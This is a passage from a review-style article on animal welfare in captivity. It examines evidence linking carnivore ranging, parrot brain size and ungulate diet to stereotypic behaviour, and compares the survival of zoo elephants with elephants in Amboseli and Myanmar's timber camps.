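This finding is much less secure. If none of eight independent traits had any effect, there would still be about a 22% chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.03 or lower. The polar bear was influential here too. In zoos, 51.7% of its cubs died in their first year, compared with an estimated 45% in the wild. Without the polar bear, the share fell from 28% to 16% and the p-value rose to 0.05, or nearly 0.10 in a two-tailed test. The model with both the ratio and the age of eye-opening was no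 longer significant (p = 0.13).

The result still has some value as a second line of evidence, because zoo birth records avoid the main bias in the pacing data. A link in the same direction makes it a little more likely that the ratio reflects welfare in general. But the effect is small and the sample is about 20 species, so the result needs to be repeated with other births before anyone can rely on it.

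### Home range is part of the ratio

Bandeli and colleagues concluded that itinerant lifestyles matter and that range size has no independent effect. Cosby (2024), in *Enhancing Animal Welfare in Captivity*, an article from the researchers' own university, wrote more simply that how animals use their range matters and its size does not. The formula shows why this claim is too strong.

The name "annual travel distance" is misleading, because this denominator of the DD:AD ratio is the size of the home range, expressed as a length. The distance an animal travels in a year is the sum of its daily distances, so dividing the average daily distance by that sum would give 1/365 for every species.

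Suppose two species both travel 5 km a day, but one has a range of 25 km² and the other a range of 2,500 km². If the ranges are circular, their circumferences are 17.7 km and 177 km, so the ratios of daily distance to circumference are 0.28 and 0.028. A model based on this ratio predicts more pacing in the second species solely because its range is larger.

Logarithms make this clearer, because they turn division into subtraction:

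log(DD:AD) = log(DD) − ½ log(home range) − a constant.

If route-tracing rises by b for each unit that the logarithm of the ratio falls, the model is the same as

route-tracing = constant − b × log(DD) + ½b × log(home range).

A larger home range still predicts more route-tracing. The reanalysis adds daily distance as a predictor, and animals that travel farther each day are predicted to route-trace less. Using the ratio means that home range always has half the weight of daily distance.

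Adding home range to this model as a second predictor, with coefficient c, changes the last term to (½b + c) × log(home range). Testing whether home range has an independent effect means testing whether c differs from zero. When the researchers excluded the polar bear, c no longer differed significantly from zero (p = 0.41). This means that home range added nothing detectable to the weight it already had within the ratio, not that it has no effect. The algebra is exact only if both variables are on a logarithmic scale, but home range is part of the ratio on any scale.

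The ratio was therefore also likely to pass the first check. Because it is daily distance divided by the square root of home range, it will usually fall as home range rises, unless daily distance rises as fast as that square root.

The ratio does add information about daily travel. Among species with ranges of the same size, those that travel less each day pace more. Kroshko and colleagues had already found this as a trend in mostly the same data. This also explains why daily distance predicted nothing alone but greatly improved the prediction when combined with range size. Wide-ranging species tend to travel further each day, so the effect of their large ranges hides the opposite effect of daily distance.

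This strengthens the case against lack of exercise as the cause of pacing. A fairer test of whether the ratio can replace home range would include daily distance and home range as separate predictors, estimate their weights from the data, and check whether the ratio alone predicts just as well.

### Whether a low ratio means an itinerant life

A low ratio can have several causes. One animal might stay in a valley for three months and then move to another. A second might travel steadily around its whole range every 25 days, and a third might move slowly. All three could have a ratio of 0.04, but only the first fits the description of an itinerant lifestyle.

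The panda's range is small for a bear, and its ratio is low because it travels so little each day. The ratio alone would not have shown that pandas relocate, but Bandeli and colleagues cite field studies in which pandas moved between sites to follow changes in the protein content of bamboo. Georgia Mason, the study's senior author, told Cosby that she was surprised and pleased that the results helped to explain pandas, which have small ranges but are prone to pacing and notoriously hard to breed.

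The claim about pandas is only a prediction, though, because the researchers had too few data to include the species. The 2016 database offers little support for it. The three pandas in it that route-traced did so about 5% of the time, less than most of the other species did, but three animals are too few to settle the matter.

The researchers also predicted that coyotes would do well in captivity because their ratio is high, and that wolves would pace severely and lose many young because theirs is low. In the older records of infant deaths, however, 44% of captive-born coyotes died within 30 days and only 20% of wolves. The coyote figure comes from just 30 births, compared with 2,061 for the wolf, so better data could reverse the order. Coyotes would also be a useful test for pacing. They chase prey over long distances, so the hunting hypothesis predicts that they will pace a lot, while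 their high ratio predicts that they will not.

Researchers could measure itinerancy more directly by recording how long animals stay in each place, how often they return and how many dens they use in a year. Bandeli and colleagues considered the number of dens but could not find it for most species. More tracking data have since become available. In *Wild canids and felids differ in their reliance on reused travel routeways*, Fagan et al. (2025) analysed satellite tracks of 1,239 animals from 34 species of the dog and cat families, and found that the dog family had about 15% more repeatedly used routes for a given area of home range than the cat family. Similar tracks could show which species stay in one place and then relocate, but this dataset covers only animals with stable ranges, which would exclude true nomads.

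A Royal Society press release, reproduced by Scimex as *Polar bear's nomadic lifestyle makes zoo life a bore*, presents the itinerant lifestyle as the reason polar bears are so hard to keep well. But the evidence is a correlation across 19 species, and it relies on an indirect measure of that lifestyle.

### Control, novelty and cognitive challenge

If moving between places matters, a zoo needs to know what the animal gets from it. The 2016 study had suggested control and novelty. Bandeli and colleagues kept both and added cognitive challenge.

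A wild animal controls when it leaves a place, which way it goes and where it settles. Pacing in captivity could be a frustrated attempt to relocate. If so, the remedy would be to give the animal more choices, such as linked enclosures, several dens and constant access to areas away from the public. The animal could also control its own lighting, showers or heating.

If the animal misses novelty instead, an enclosure that never changes may bore it. Zoos could then rotate animals between enclosures, let exhibits change with the seasons, provide interesting views or regularly introduce new objects.

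Or the animal may lack cognitive challenge. In the wild it has to remember where food and shelter are, weigh different kinds of information and find its way. Puzzles, training sessions and mazes could exercise those abilities.

Comparing species cannot separate these ideas, because a life of moving between places would involve all three, but changing how animals are housed could. A tiger that keepers move to a different enclosure each day on their own schedule gets novelty without control, while one that can move freely between two familiar enclosures gets control with little novelty. A puzzle feeder in an unchanged enclosure offers challenge without a new place to live. Some zoos have tried such changes, but when Bandeli and colleagues wrote, nobody had assessed which works best.

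The researchers doubt that extra space, running wheels or foraging enrichment would solve the problem on its own, because home range had no effect beyond that of the ratio and daily distance did not predict pacing. They add that foraging enrichment reduces route-tracing by only about half on average.

The argument about exercise is sound but limited, and the argument about space is weaker. It relies on treating the ratio as separate from range size. A comparison of wild ranges also cannot show what happens when a zoo enlarges an enclosure, since no zoo keeps polar bears in anything close to a natural range. The San Diego study, *Impacts of natural history and exhibit factors on carnivore welfare* (2018), linked larger enclosures to lower infant mortality. Several of the 2023 researchers' own suggestions, such as linked enclosures and multiple dens, also need room. Their position is most convincing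 as a claim that empty space is unlikely to be enough.

### Caged mink and the European opinion of 2025

Bandeli and colleagues noticed that the two carnivores most often farmed for fur, the red fox and the American mink, have fairly high ratios. Farmers have also tried to breed Canadian lynx and several martens. The researchers suggest that sedentary species cope better with farming because they naturally spend their lives in one small, familiar area.

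Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues (2025) cite the DD:AD result in their discussion of floor area in *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The European Commission had asked EFSA, its scientific adviser on animal welfare, to assess the cages now in use after a citizens' initiative called on the European Union to ban fur farming. Nielsen and colleagues accept that the mink's small range and high ratio would help it adapt better to captivity than more itinerant carnivores, at least as far as stereotypic behaviour is concerned.

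The opinion reports that mink in standard cages, which are 30 cm wide, 90 cm long and 45 cm high, showed more stereotypic behaviour than mink in three linked cages of the same size. Researchers saw none in large outdoor aviaries with open water and plenty of enrichment. Pacing mink on farms may cover up to four times the distance they would travel in a day in the wild. This fits the finding that carnivores do not pace because they have too little distance to travel, although Nielsen and colleagues mention that the mink may be motivated to run without interruption, which a cage prevents.

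Most of these studies changed the size of the cage and its contents together. One that varied them separately found that doubling the cage size had no effect, while adding objects reduced stereotypic behaviour and fur-chewing. In another experiment, mink valued an empty compartment less than compartments containing a water bath, new objects or a hay box. These results agree with Bandeli and colleagues' doubts about space alone, but only for very small spaces. Nobody has tested mink in an enclosure more than three times the standard size without adding anything to it.

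Nielsen and colleagues concluded that restricted movement can be neither prevented nor substantially mitigated in the current cages, because these have too little floor area, height and structure. They reached the same conclusion about the mink's inability to explore and forage. A cage with 0.27 m² of floor is inadequate even if a high DD:AD ratio means that mink cope with captivity better than polar bears do. According to the opinion, a substantial improvement would require a different kind of enclosure, with enough room for structures that let mink run, climb, explore and forage.

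## Does a large brain make captivity harder?

Bandeli and colleagues suggested that itinerant carnivores may lack cognitive challenge in zoos. If so, intelligent species might find captivity especially hard, however far they range in the wild. People have long said this of apes, elephants and dolphins. Captivity is often predictable and leaves an animal few decisions to make, so an intelligent one may become bored or frustrated.

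The opposite prediction, that a large brain makes captivity easier, is about as plausible. Intelligent animals can change their behaviour to suit new conditions, such as captivity. Birds with relatively large brains are more likely to establish themselves when people release them in unfamiliar places, and species with broad diets or habitats have proved easier to domesticate. On this view, small-brained specialists should do worst in captivity. *Nature calls* (Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and colleagues, 2021) sets out both predictions before testing them on parrots.

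### Absolute and relative brain size

Nobody has comparable intelligence tests for dozens of species, so researchers use brain size as a stand-in. Absolute brain size is the brain's volume or weight, while relative brain size is how far it exceeds or falls short of what is typical for an animal of the same body weight.

Across species, brain weight rises less than proportionally with body weight. Suppose a typical 1 kg animal has a 10 g brain and brain weight rises with body weight to the power of 0.75. A typical 16 kg animal would then have an 80 g brain, because 16 to the power of 0.75 is 8. A 1 kg parrot with a 14 g brain has a smaller brain than the 16 kg animal, but a larger one relative to its body size, because its brain is 40% heavier than expected for its weight. Researchers make the same adjustment in a regression by including body mass alongside brain size.

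The choice between absolute and relative brain size matters most for elephants. *Putative neural consequences of captivity for elephants and cetaceans* (Jacobs, Rally and colleagues, 2021) reports that an African elephant's brain weighs about 5,000 g but is only slightly larger than expected for its body size. Many toothed whales have brains that are large by both measures. Parrots have small brains, but they are often as large relative to body size as those of primates.

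Neither measure is a reliable guide to intelligence. The African elephant's brain has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to process sensation and control movement. Its neocortex, the outer layer most closely associated with reasoning, has 5.6 billion, compared with 16.3 billion in humans. Kroshko and colleagues justified their use of brain volume partly by citing a 2007 comparison of non-human primates by Deaner and colleagues, which found that absolute size predicted cognitive ability better than a measure of relative size. But the published tests on captive carnivores and parrots both used relative size, so they provide little evidence on whether a brain that is large in absolute terms makes captivity harder.

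### Opposite results in carnivores and parrots

The carnivore test used cranial volumes from the 2016 database. For parrots, Mellor and colleagues surveyed pet owners online for 15 months and got usable data on 1,378 birds of 50 species. For each species, they calculated the share of birds that damaged their own feathers, the share that had other oral habits such as biting the cage bars, and the share that had whole-body habits such as route-tracing. They also took hatching rates for 115 species from a 1991 census of private breeding collections in the United States.

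The table shows the share of variation between species that relative brain size accounted for. The carnivore percentages and species numbers are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Outcome | Species | Variation accounted for | Result for larger brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnivores: all stereotypic behaviour | about 19 | 12% | more, not significant |
| Carnivores: route-tracing | about 17 | 13% | less, not significant |
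| Carnivores: infant mortality | about 39 | under 1% | no difference |
| Parrots: oral habits other than feather damage | up to 50 | 26% | more, significant |
| Parrots: whole-body forms | up to 50 | 19% | more, significant |
| Parrots: feather damage | up to 50 | 2% | no clear difference |
| Parrots: hatching rate | up to 115 | under 1% | no difference |

The carnivore result is weak evidence that brain size makes no difference to stereotypic behaviour. With only 17 species, brain size would have had to explain about 25% of the variation to reach significance, so an effect as strong as the one on whole-body behaviour in parrots would have been missed. However, the estimated trend was towards less route-tracing in larger-brained carnivores, which makes a parrot-like effect less likely. The null result for infant mortality is stronger evidence because it comes from more species.

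The two studies also measured different things. The parrot study measured how many birds showed the behaviour at all, while the carnivore study measured how much time affected animals spent on it. If intelligence makes an animal more likely to start pacing but doesn't affect how long it paces, only the parrot study's method would detect the effect.

Bandeli and colleagues almost ran a more specific test in carnivores. They expected hippocampal volume to rise with home range, as it does in primates, but dropped the measure when it did not. It is therefore still unknown whether carnivores with a large hippocampus do worse in zoos. The researchers want to try again with more species and to look at traits such as attraction to novelty.

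### How much the parrot result proves

The link between brain size and stereotypic behaviour in parrots did not depend on any one species, and the analysis accounted for how many birds lived in standard cages. The study tested many combinations of traits and outcomes, including 27 for stereotypic behaviour alone. If all 50 species had brain measurements, the p-value for oral habits would be about 0.0002, which would easily survive a strict correction for 27 tests. The p-value for whole-body forms would be about 0.002, which would be borderline.

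It is less clear that intelligence is the reason. Mellor and colleagues also counted published reports of wild parrots finding new foods or new ways to feed, a more direct measure of intelligence than brain volume. These innovations predicted none of the outcomes, even after a correction for how much researchers had studied each species. The breadth of a species' diet or habitat didn't predict them either, so flexible generalists seemed neither better nor worse off than specialists.

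The hatching rates did not support the hypothesis either. Mellor and colleagues suspect a false negative, because inbreeding, artificial incubation and a shortage of suitable mates also affect hatching. They found, for example, that species with few pairs in captivity hatched fewer chicks. They acknowledge that small-brained parrots may suffer just as much but become inactive instead of stereotypic. They think this is less likely, partly because domesticated birds tend to have smaller brains than their wild relatives, which may mean that captivity favours small-brained birds. This evidence is indirect. The survey shows fairly convincingly that larger-brained species are more prone to stereotypic behaviour as pets, but not that their welfare is worse overall.

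If captivity is worse for large-brained animals, the survey cannot show why. The explanations Mellor and colleagues offer, such as too little exploration, learning or control, are much the same as those proposed for itinerant carnivores.

### Feeding, travel and mating

Feather damage, which affected 20.8% of the birds in the survey, followed a different pattern. It was more common in species whose wild diet needs a lot of handling, such as tree seeds, nuts and insects. The share of these foods in the wild diet accounted for 16% of the variation. Wild parrots spend 40–75% of their active time foraging, while many pet birds eat processed food from a dish. Pet birds may damage their feathers because they still have the urge to tear and crush, although they may also be trying to make up for something their diet lacks.

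An experiment with grey parrots supports the idea of an urge to forage. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage in Healthy and Feather Damaging Grey Parrots* (2023) found that both healthy and feather-damaging birds worked to extract pellets from feeding devices. Birds that were willing to work for food and spent longer doing so were the most likely to regain their plumage. But the feather-damaging birds worked less than the healthy ones, so their urge to forage may be weaker, or the condition may have changed how they make decisions.

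Feeding also matters in ungulates (hoofed mammals). Lewis, Parker and colleagues (2022) compiled data on 38 species and, unusually, included both species traits and individual animals' housing in the same model. According to Mellor and Mason's commentary, stereotypic behaviour was more common in browsers, which eat leaves and other non-grass plants, than in grazers, which eat grass. It was also more common in animals that received processed pellets or separate meals instead of constant access to food. Natural ranging and activity levels had no discernible effect.

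Browsers also die earlier relative to their species' maximum lifespan. Müller and colleagues (2011) found that female moose in zoos live on average for 27% of that maximum and female giraffes, also browsers, for 36%. The figure for the Arabian oryx, a grazer, is 59%. Mellor and Mason later compared 21 ungulate species and found that those with reports of stereotypic behaviour had shorter relative lifespans, by about 7 percentage points (p = 0.04). They call this result provisional because some species were represented by very few animals.

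Lewis and colleagues also found more stereotypic behaviour in naturally promiscuous ungulates, and suggested that captivity frustrates their urge to find mates. Mellor and Mason are cautious about this because the data included no monogamous species and had gaps that made it impossible to check whether promiscuous species simply eat different food.

In their 2013 comparison of zoo primates, Pomerantz, Meiri and Terkel linked larger natural groups with hair-plucking. Mellor and Mason also count daily travel as a risk factor for primates, although its link with route-tracing may have fallen short of statistical significance.

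| Group | Ranging or travel | Feeding | Social life or mating | Relative brain size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnivores | predicts route-tracing | no reliable effect | not tested | no effect found |
| Primates | predicts route-tracing, perhaps weakly | not tested | group size predicts hair-plucking | not tested |
| Ungulates | no effect found | browsers do worse | promiscuous species do worse | not tested |
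| Parrots | no effect found | food handling predicts feather damage | group size does not predict problems | predicts oral and whole-body forms |

In 2016, long chases seemed to predict pacing in carnivores, but Mellor and Mason report that later work did not replicate this. The carnivore entry for feeding reflects the later work.

Ranging therefore predicts problems only in groups whose typical stereotypic behaviour is walking or swimming a route, while feeding predicts problems in groups that chew, lick or pluck. This fits the idea that each group has its own behavioural needs and that the form of stereotypic behaviour reflects the need that captivity frustrates. Brain size in parrots is the exception, because it predicted both whole-body and oral forms. We would expect this if a large brain brought a general need for stimulation, but so far only parrots show the pattern.

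### Too few elephants and cetaceans for a comparison

People who argue that large-brained species do not belong in captivity most often have elephants and cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) in mind, but these animals are among the hardest to include in this kind of comparison. Zoos keep essentially two species of elephant, the African savanna elephant and the Asian elephant. Two species give only one independent contrast, and a line through the origin fits a single contrast perfectly whether or not the two traits are related.

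Adding elephants to a comparison of all mammals would not help much. Their closest living relatives are hyraxes and sea cows. Compared with hyraxes, elephants have larger brains and bodies, live longer, range further and have more complex societies. If elephants did badly in zoos, any of these differences could explain it equally well. The effect of absolute brain size is especially hard to isolate because brain size, home range and the cost of a suitable enclosure all rise with body size across mammals.

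Few of the roughly 86 cetacean species live in captivity. Baleen whales are too large, and aquariums cannot easily accommodate the way they feed. *An update on captive cetacean welfare* (Marino, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) reports that common bottlenose dolphins make up about 87% of captive cetaceans. North America has about 480 of them in captivity, compared with about 60 belugas and 18 orcas. Aquariums also keep pilot whales, white-sided dolphins and a few others, but a species average based on a handful of animals in one or two pools would mostly reflect conditions in those pools.

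Mellor and colleagues are more hopeful and call both primates and cetaceans ideal subjects for future comparisons. This seems right for primates, since zoos keep many species with very different brain sizes. A comparison of cetaceans would fall well short of the usual guideline of 20 species unless researchers accepted poor data for most of the species, though it might still detect a very large effect.

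### The argument that captivity harms large brains

Jacobs and colleagues argue, by inference from experiments with other animals, that captivity probably damages the brains of elephants and cetaceans.

The oldest of these experiments began at the University of California, Berkeley, about sixty years earlier. Researchers divided young rats from the same litters among three kinds of housing. Some lived alone in small, bare cages, some in groups without objects, and some in groups in larger cages with toys that the researchers changed often. The isolated rats developed a thinner cortex than the rats with company and toys. Their neurons had fewer branches and connections, and the blood supply to the cortex was poorer. Researchers later found similar differences in other animals. Marmosets that spent one month in standard cages had less branching in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in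 planning, than marmosets in more complex housing.

The review also cites evidence that long-term stress keeps hormones such as cortisol high, which in laboratory animals harms the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions. It links stereotypic behaviour to disturbed activity in the basal ganglia, which help to control movement and habit. Elephants and cetaceans have all of these structures, and in captivity they show stereotypic behaviour and illnesses that resemble those of other animals in poor housing. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the same brain changes probably underlie this behaviour and these illnesses.

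Researchers have measured only the normal anatomy of these animals and the health and behaviour of captive individuals. They have weighed brains, estimated numbers of neurons and traced the shapes of individual cells. Even this anatomical work relies on very little material, since researchers had preserved only three African elephant brains well enough for detailed study under the microscope when the review appeared. Nobody had compared the brains of captive and wild elephants, or of dolphins in good and poor housing. The findings of a thinner cortex, sparser connections and a shrunken hippocampus all come from other species, mostly rodents.

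Jacobs, a neuroscientist at Colorado College, acknowledges this in an affidavit published by the Nonhuman Rights Project, which goes to court on behalf of captive animals. He writes that no such research has been completed on elephants or cetaceans, because it would mean killing them. His popular writing is less cautious. The subtitle of his 2020 article in The Conversation, *The neural cruelty of captivity*, states as fact that keeping large mammals in zoos and aquariums damages their brains. Jacobs (2025) also cites the review in a declaration for a court case in Pittsburgh.

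The inference from rodents is reasonable because mammalian brains have much in common, but some differences could matter. Cetaceans have a smaller hippocampus and amygdala than expected for their size, and according to the review, it is unclear whether this makes them more or less vulnerable. Elephant neurons branch less and spread more widely than those of other mammals.

A larger problem is that the evidence has little to do with brain size. The review's examples of animals whose brains respond to their surroundings include mice, pigeons, crayfish and octopuses. If barren housing changes a mouse's brain, it probably changes an elephant's too, but this gives no reason to think that the elephant is harmed more. To show that, researchers would have to find that the same deprivation has larger effects in larger-brained species.

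Direct evidence from zoos is scarce for all kinds of animals. *The endangered brain*, a review of how captivity affects animals' brains and behaviour, attributes this to small numbers, long lives and the difficulty of sedating large or delicate animals for a scan. It also notes that a lack of evidence does not mean captivity has no effect. Researchers could compare the brains of animals that died naturally in zoos and in the wild, but they would need to preserve the brains quickly and wait many years to collect enough.

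### Whether zoo dolphins live in impoverished conditions

In the most direct published criticism, *Are Dolphins Kept in Impoverished Environments?*, Jaakkola (2023) accepts that barren housing harms the brain but objects that Jacobs and colleagues treat "captive" and "impoverished" as the same thing. All the rats in the original experiments were captive, including those with healthy brains, but their housing differed in quality.

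"Impoverished" in those experiments meant living alone in a small space with nothing to do. Accreditation standards require aquariums to keep dolphins in suitable groups and provide enrichment, and about 75% of dolphin facilities in the United States and Europe belong to an accrediting body. Jaakkola therefore places typical dolphin housing between the standard and enriched conditions.

This shows that the label does not fit, but the housing could still be inadequate. The rat experiments compared cages with one another, so they did not measure how much space or variety a dolphin needs. Jaakkola admits that there is no agreed definition of a small enclosure, and she considers whether dolphins need more than other animals do. She answers that they would then show signs of it, and that such signs are rare. In a study of 18 dolphins at six facilities, stereotypic route-tracing took up less than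 1% of observations.

She also disputes the evidence on aggression and depression. No study had compared how aggressive dolphins are in captivity and in the wild. Jacobs and colleagues had listed floating still and loss of appetite as possible symptoms of depression, but they did not say how many animals showed them or rule out illness and old age. These criticisms are fair, but captive dolphins may still be depressed. A low rate of route-tracing does not rule this out, because stressed dolphins might become inactive instead.

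Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Jaakkola works at the Dolphin Research Center in Florida, which keeps dolphins, and several of Jacobs's co-authors work for sanctuaries or animal-protection groups.

In the 2025 update, the six researchers who wrote the 2021 review return to cetaceans and accept that a large survey of accredited aquariums found no route-tracing in dolphins, and that training and enrichment can improve welfare. They still describe stereotypic behaviour as a sign of abnormal brain function, arguing that the basal ganglia are similar across mammals. This goes further than the evidence allows, because the link between stereotypic behaviour and abnormal brain function is uncertain even in laboratory mice.

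Their stronger point is that the reassuring results come mostly from bottlenose dolphins in accredited facilities. China has more than 100 facilities with dolphins, and the main American accrediting body, the Association of Zoos and Aquariums, has approved only one of them. Orcas may also fare differently from bottlenose dolphins. Captive orcas commonly have badly worn or broken teeth, mainly from biting and grinding on hard tank surfaces.

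## Survival records of elephants, cetaceans and large carnivores

Zoos and aquariums keep too few species of elephants and cetaceans for the analysis that linked home range to pacing in carnivores. Researchers can still test whether members of a given species die sooner in zoos than elsewhere. If wide-ranging or large-brained animals cope badly with confinement, elephants and dolphins should gain less than other mammals from regular food, veterinary care and the absence of predators, and might even die younger than they would in the wild.

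Zoos record births and deaths, and a death leaves less room for interpretation than pacing or stillness. Survival comparisons are weakest in their choice of the wild or semi-wild population to compare with zoo animals. Much of the disagreement about elephants comes from that choice.

### Estimating life spans while many animals are alive

An elephant born in 1990 could still be alive in 2050. A researcher who counted only dead elephants would greatly underestimate how long elephants live, because any recently born animals among them must have died young.

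The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, uses each animal for as long as its records last. Each time an animal dies, the researcher multiplies the running survival estimate by the share of animals under observation at that age that survived. An animal still alive when its records end is censored, meaning that it drops out of later calculations without counting as a death. The median life span is the age at which the estimated share surviving falls to half.

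Here is the calculation for ten invented females.

| Age | What happens | Females under observation | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one dies | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | records of one end | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | one dies | 8 | 79% |
| 15 | records of one end | 7 | 79% |
| 20 | one dies | 6 | 66% |
| 25 | records of one end | 5 | 66% |
| 30 | one dies | 4 | 49% |
| 35 to 45 | records of the last three end | 3 | 49% |

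The median life span is 30 years, although the four females that died were on average 15.5 years old. The method assumes that censored animals would have died at the same rate as animals of the same age that remained under observation. If zoos tended to send sick elephants to places that keep no records, the estimate would be too high.

### European zoos, Amboseli and Myanmar

Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2008), in *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants*, applied this method to 786 females (302 African and 484 Asian) that had lived in European zoos between 1960 and 2005. They left out males because there were too few. Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason, who had made the 2003 comparison of carnivores, both worked on the study.

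For African elephants, the reference population was 1,089 females in and around Amboseli National Park in Kenya, where researchers have followed individual elephants since 1972. For Asian elephants, it was 2,905 females that worked for the Myanma Timber Enterprise, a state-owned logging operation. The study's researchers chose populations that had enough food and that nobody hunted, because they reasoned that zoos should at least match them.

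| | Median life span | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| African, born in zoos | 16.9 years | 16.4 to unknown |
| African, Amboseli, without human-caused deaths | 56.0 years | 51.5 to unknown |
| African, Amboseli, all deaths | 35.9 years | 33.8 to 40.3 |
| Asian, born in zoos | 18.9 years | 17.7 to 34.0 |
| Asian, born in timber camps | 41.7 years | 38.2 to 44.6 |

The best-known figure, 16.9 years, is also among the least certain. Its confidence interval has no upper limit because too few zoo-born African females had reached an age old enough to determine one. The figure also describes only a minority of zoo elephants. An earlier draft, *Compromised survivorship, fecundity and population persistence in zoo elephants*, reports that only 18.6% of the females in European zoos in 2004 had been born in captivity. It also reports that wild-born African females had short lives in zoos,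 about half as long as those of Amboseli females that were not killed by humans.

Juveniles, aged one to ten, survived at least as well in zoos as in the reference populations, but adults survived less well. Adult African females had begun to live longer in zoos, but in 2005 their risk of dying was still 2.8 times that of Amboseli females, again excluding deaths caused by humans. The confidence interval was 1.2 to 6.5, so the excess could have been small or very large. Adult Asian females showed no clear improvement.

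Only Asian elephants had clearly worse infant survival in zoos. A female's first pregnancy there had a 42% chance of producing a calf that survived to age one, compared with 83% in the timber camps. For African elephants, a table in Scientific American's *Truncated Lives* gives first-year losses from first pregnancies as 25.9% in zoos and 18.7% in Amboseli, but the difference was not statistically significant. The draft lists the main causes of infant death in zoos as prolonged labour, infanticide, neglect by the mother and, especially in Asian elephants, a herpes virus. Infanticide and neglect could reflect stress in the mother, but a virus can kill a calf even if its mother is not stressed.

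Scientific American's table lists the timber elephants under "In the wild", which is misleading. According to *Population genomic assessment of semi-captive Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) from Myanmar*, they work for around eight hours a day between the ages of 18 and 55, hauling and stacking logs. Outside working hours they roam and feed in the surrounding forest until morning, and they mate without supervision.

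The Asian comparison is therefore between two forms of captivity, and it suggests that captivity alone does not halve an elephant's lifespan. The timber elephants might live longer because they are free to roam at night. But they also differ from zoo elephants in climate, diet, exercise and company, and the survival records cannot separate the effects of these differences.

### The effects of zoo birth and transfer

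Asian elephants born in zoos died earlier in adulthood than wild-born Asian elephants kept in zoos. Neither having a first-time mother nor being born more recently predicted adult survival, so these factors do not explain the difference. The wild-born females had arrived at a median age of about 3.4 years, so both groups had spent most of their lives in zoos. Clubb and colleagues concluded that the cause of the zoo-born females' earlier deaths must have acted before birth or in early infancy.

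Alternatively, capture and shipping may have killed the weaker calves, leaving unusually robust animals to enter the zoo population. In Myanmar, wild-caught elephants died at about twice their later rate for up to eight years after capture. The comparison within zoos could not rule out this kind of selection.

If early life is the cause, impaired development explains the result better than frustration does, because the elephants that had experienced a larger environment lived longer. But zoo-born calves were also heavier and fatter than calves born in timber camps, and early obesity could shorten their lives without affecting the brain.

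Moving an Asian elephant from one zoo to another also raised its risk of death for four years after the move. A transfer gives an elephant a new place to live, but the elephant does not choose when to leave or which companions to leave behind. In the wild, females of both species are thought to stay with their mothers for life, so a transfer can break an elephant's closest bond. Calves taken from their mothers young also tended to die earlier, although this result was not statistically significant.

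Clubb and colleagues suggested that stress and obesity were the likely causes of the early deaths, but they had not measured either as a cause of death. According to National Geographic's *Wild Elephants Live Longer Than Their Zoo Counterparts* (2008), they called on zoos to stop importing and breeding elephants unless a zoo could guarantee them long, healthy lives.

Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council funded Mason's part of the work. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals employed Clubb and had funded earlier research by her and Mason. Two of the researchers, including Mason, had been paid consultants to animal parks.

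### Slow-living mammals gain least from zoos

Elephants are unusual among mammals in doing worse in zoos than in the wild. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière et al., 2016) compared zoo and wild populations of mammals, covering over 50 species according to a news release, *Most mammals have a greater life expectancy in zoos* (2016). Most lived longer in zoos. The benefit was greatest for species that breed early and die young, and smallest for those that mature slowly and have few offspring. Some of the slow-living species lived slightly shorter lives in zoos.

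The likely reason is that predators and other dangers kill many fast-living mammals in the wild, and zoos remove those dangers. An adult elephant has few predators, so it gains little from this protection. Slow-living mammals also tend to have large bodies, ranges and brains, so a researcher comparing survival benefits across species could easily mistake the effect of a slow pace of life for an effect of ranging or intelligence.

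This explains why elephants might gain little, but not why they would lose decades of life. Tidière and colleagues suggest that slow-living species may start breeding earlier in zoos and age faster as a result. Breeding does seem to shorten life. *Parenthood vs longevity* (Lyne, 2025) reports on an analysis of 117 mammal species in captivity that examined a trade-off between long life and having young. Over their whole lives, however, zoo elephants breed much less than the elephants of Amboseli and Myanmar, and many stop early, so having fewer births should have lengthened their lives.

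### Newer records of zoo elephants

Scherer and colleagues (2023), in *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship*, re-examined survival using records from North American and European zoos going back to 1910. Adult survival improved significantly in both species over the whole period. From 1960 onwards, the improvement was significant in African elephants but fell just short of significance in Asian elephants. Survival before the age of ten did not change significantly after 1960, and was lower in Asian elephants, most likely because of the herpes virus.

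Scherer and colleagues found that zoo elephants now survive better than some populations outside zoos and worse than others. They argue that the shape of the survival curve, and how it changes over time, matter more than a comparison with any one population. This avoids having to choose a reference population, but a trend can only show whether survival in zoos is improving. Survival could improve for decades while zoo animals still died younger than they would elsewhere.

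A larger analysis followed in July 2026, led by Fiona Sach of the Zoological Society of London (ZSL). Its title, *Temporal improvements in elephant longevity challenge the notion of compromised survival in zoos*, is a direct reply to the 2008 paper. ZSL (2026) reports that the study used records of more than 3,000 elephants in zoos around the world, and that female life expectancy rose by up to 21% and male life expectancy by up to 44% between 1960–1992 and 1992–2024.

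Species360's *Major international study finds zoo elephant survival has improved substantially* reports that infant survival in African elephants rose by 6% for females and 7% for males, and juvenile survival by 7% and 8%. The gains for Asian females were smaller, at 1% for infants and 4% for juveniles. Females of both species also showed greater lifespan equality, meaning that deaths were less spread out across ages and more of them came late in life. The data came from a shared database of zoo records run by Species360, a membership organisation formerly called ISIS.

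These juvenile gains are larger than one would expect from Scherer and colleagues' findings. The two analyses used the same database but covered different periods, and the 2026 analysis was not limited to Europe and North America.

The researchers link the improvement to changes in care since the early 1990s, including larger and more varied enclosures, softer floors, better social grouping and veterinary advances. Zoos introduced these changes together, so their individual effects cannot be separated using these records. No elephant born after 1992 was older than 32 when the data ended, so the survival figures for older ages come from animals that grew up under the earlier conditions.

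The most disputed finding is that zoo elephants' survival in the later period was comparable to or higher than that of Myanmar's timber elephants and the Kenyan populations in Amboseli and Samburu.

### Whether to count elephants that people killed

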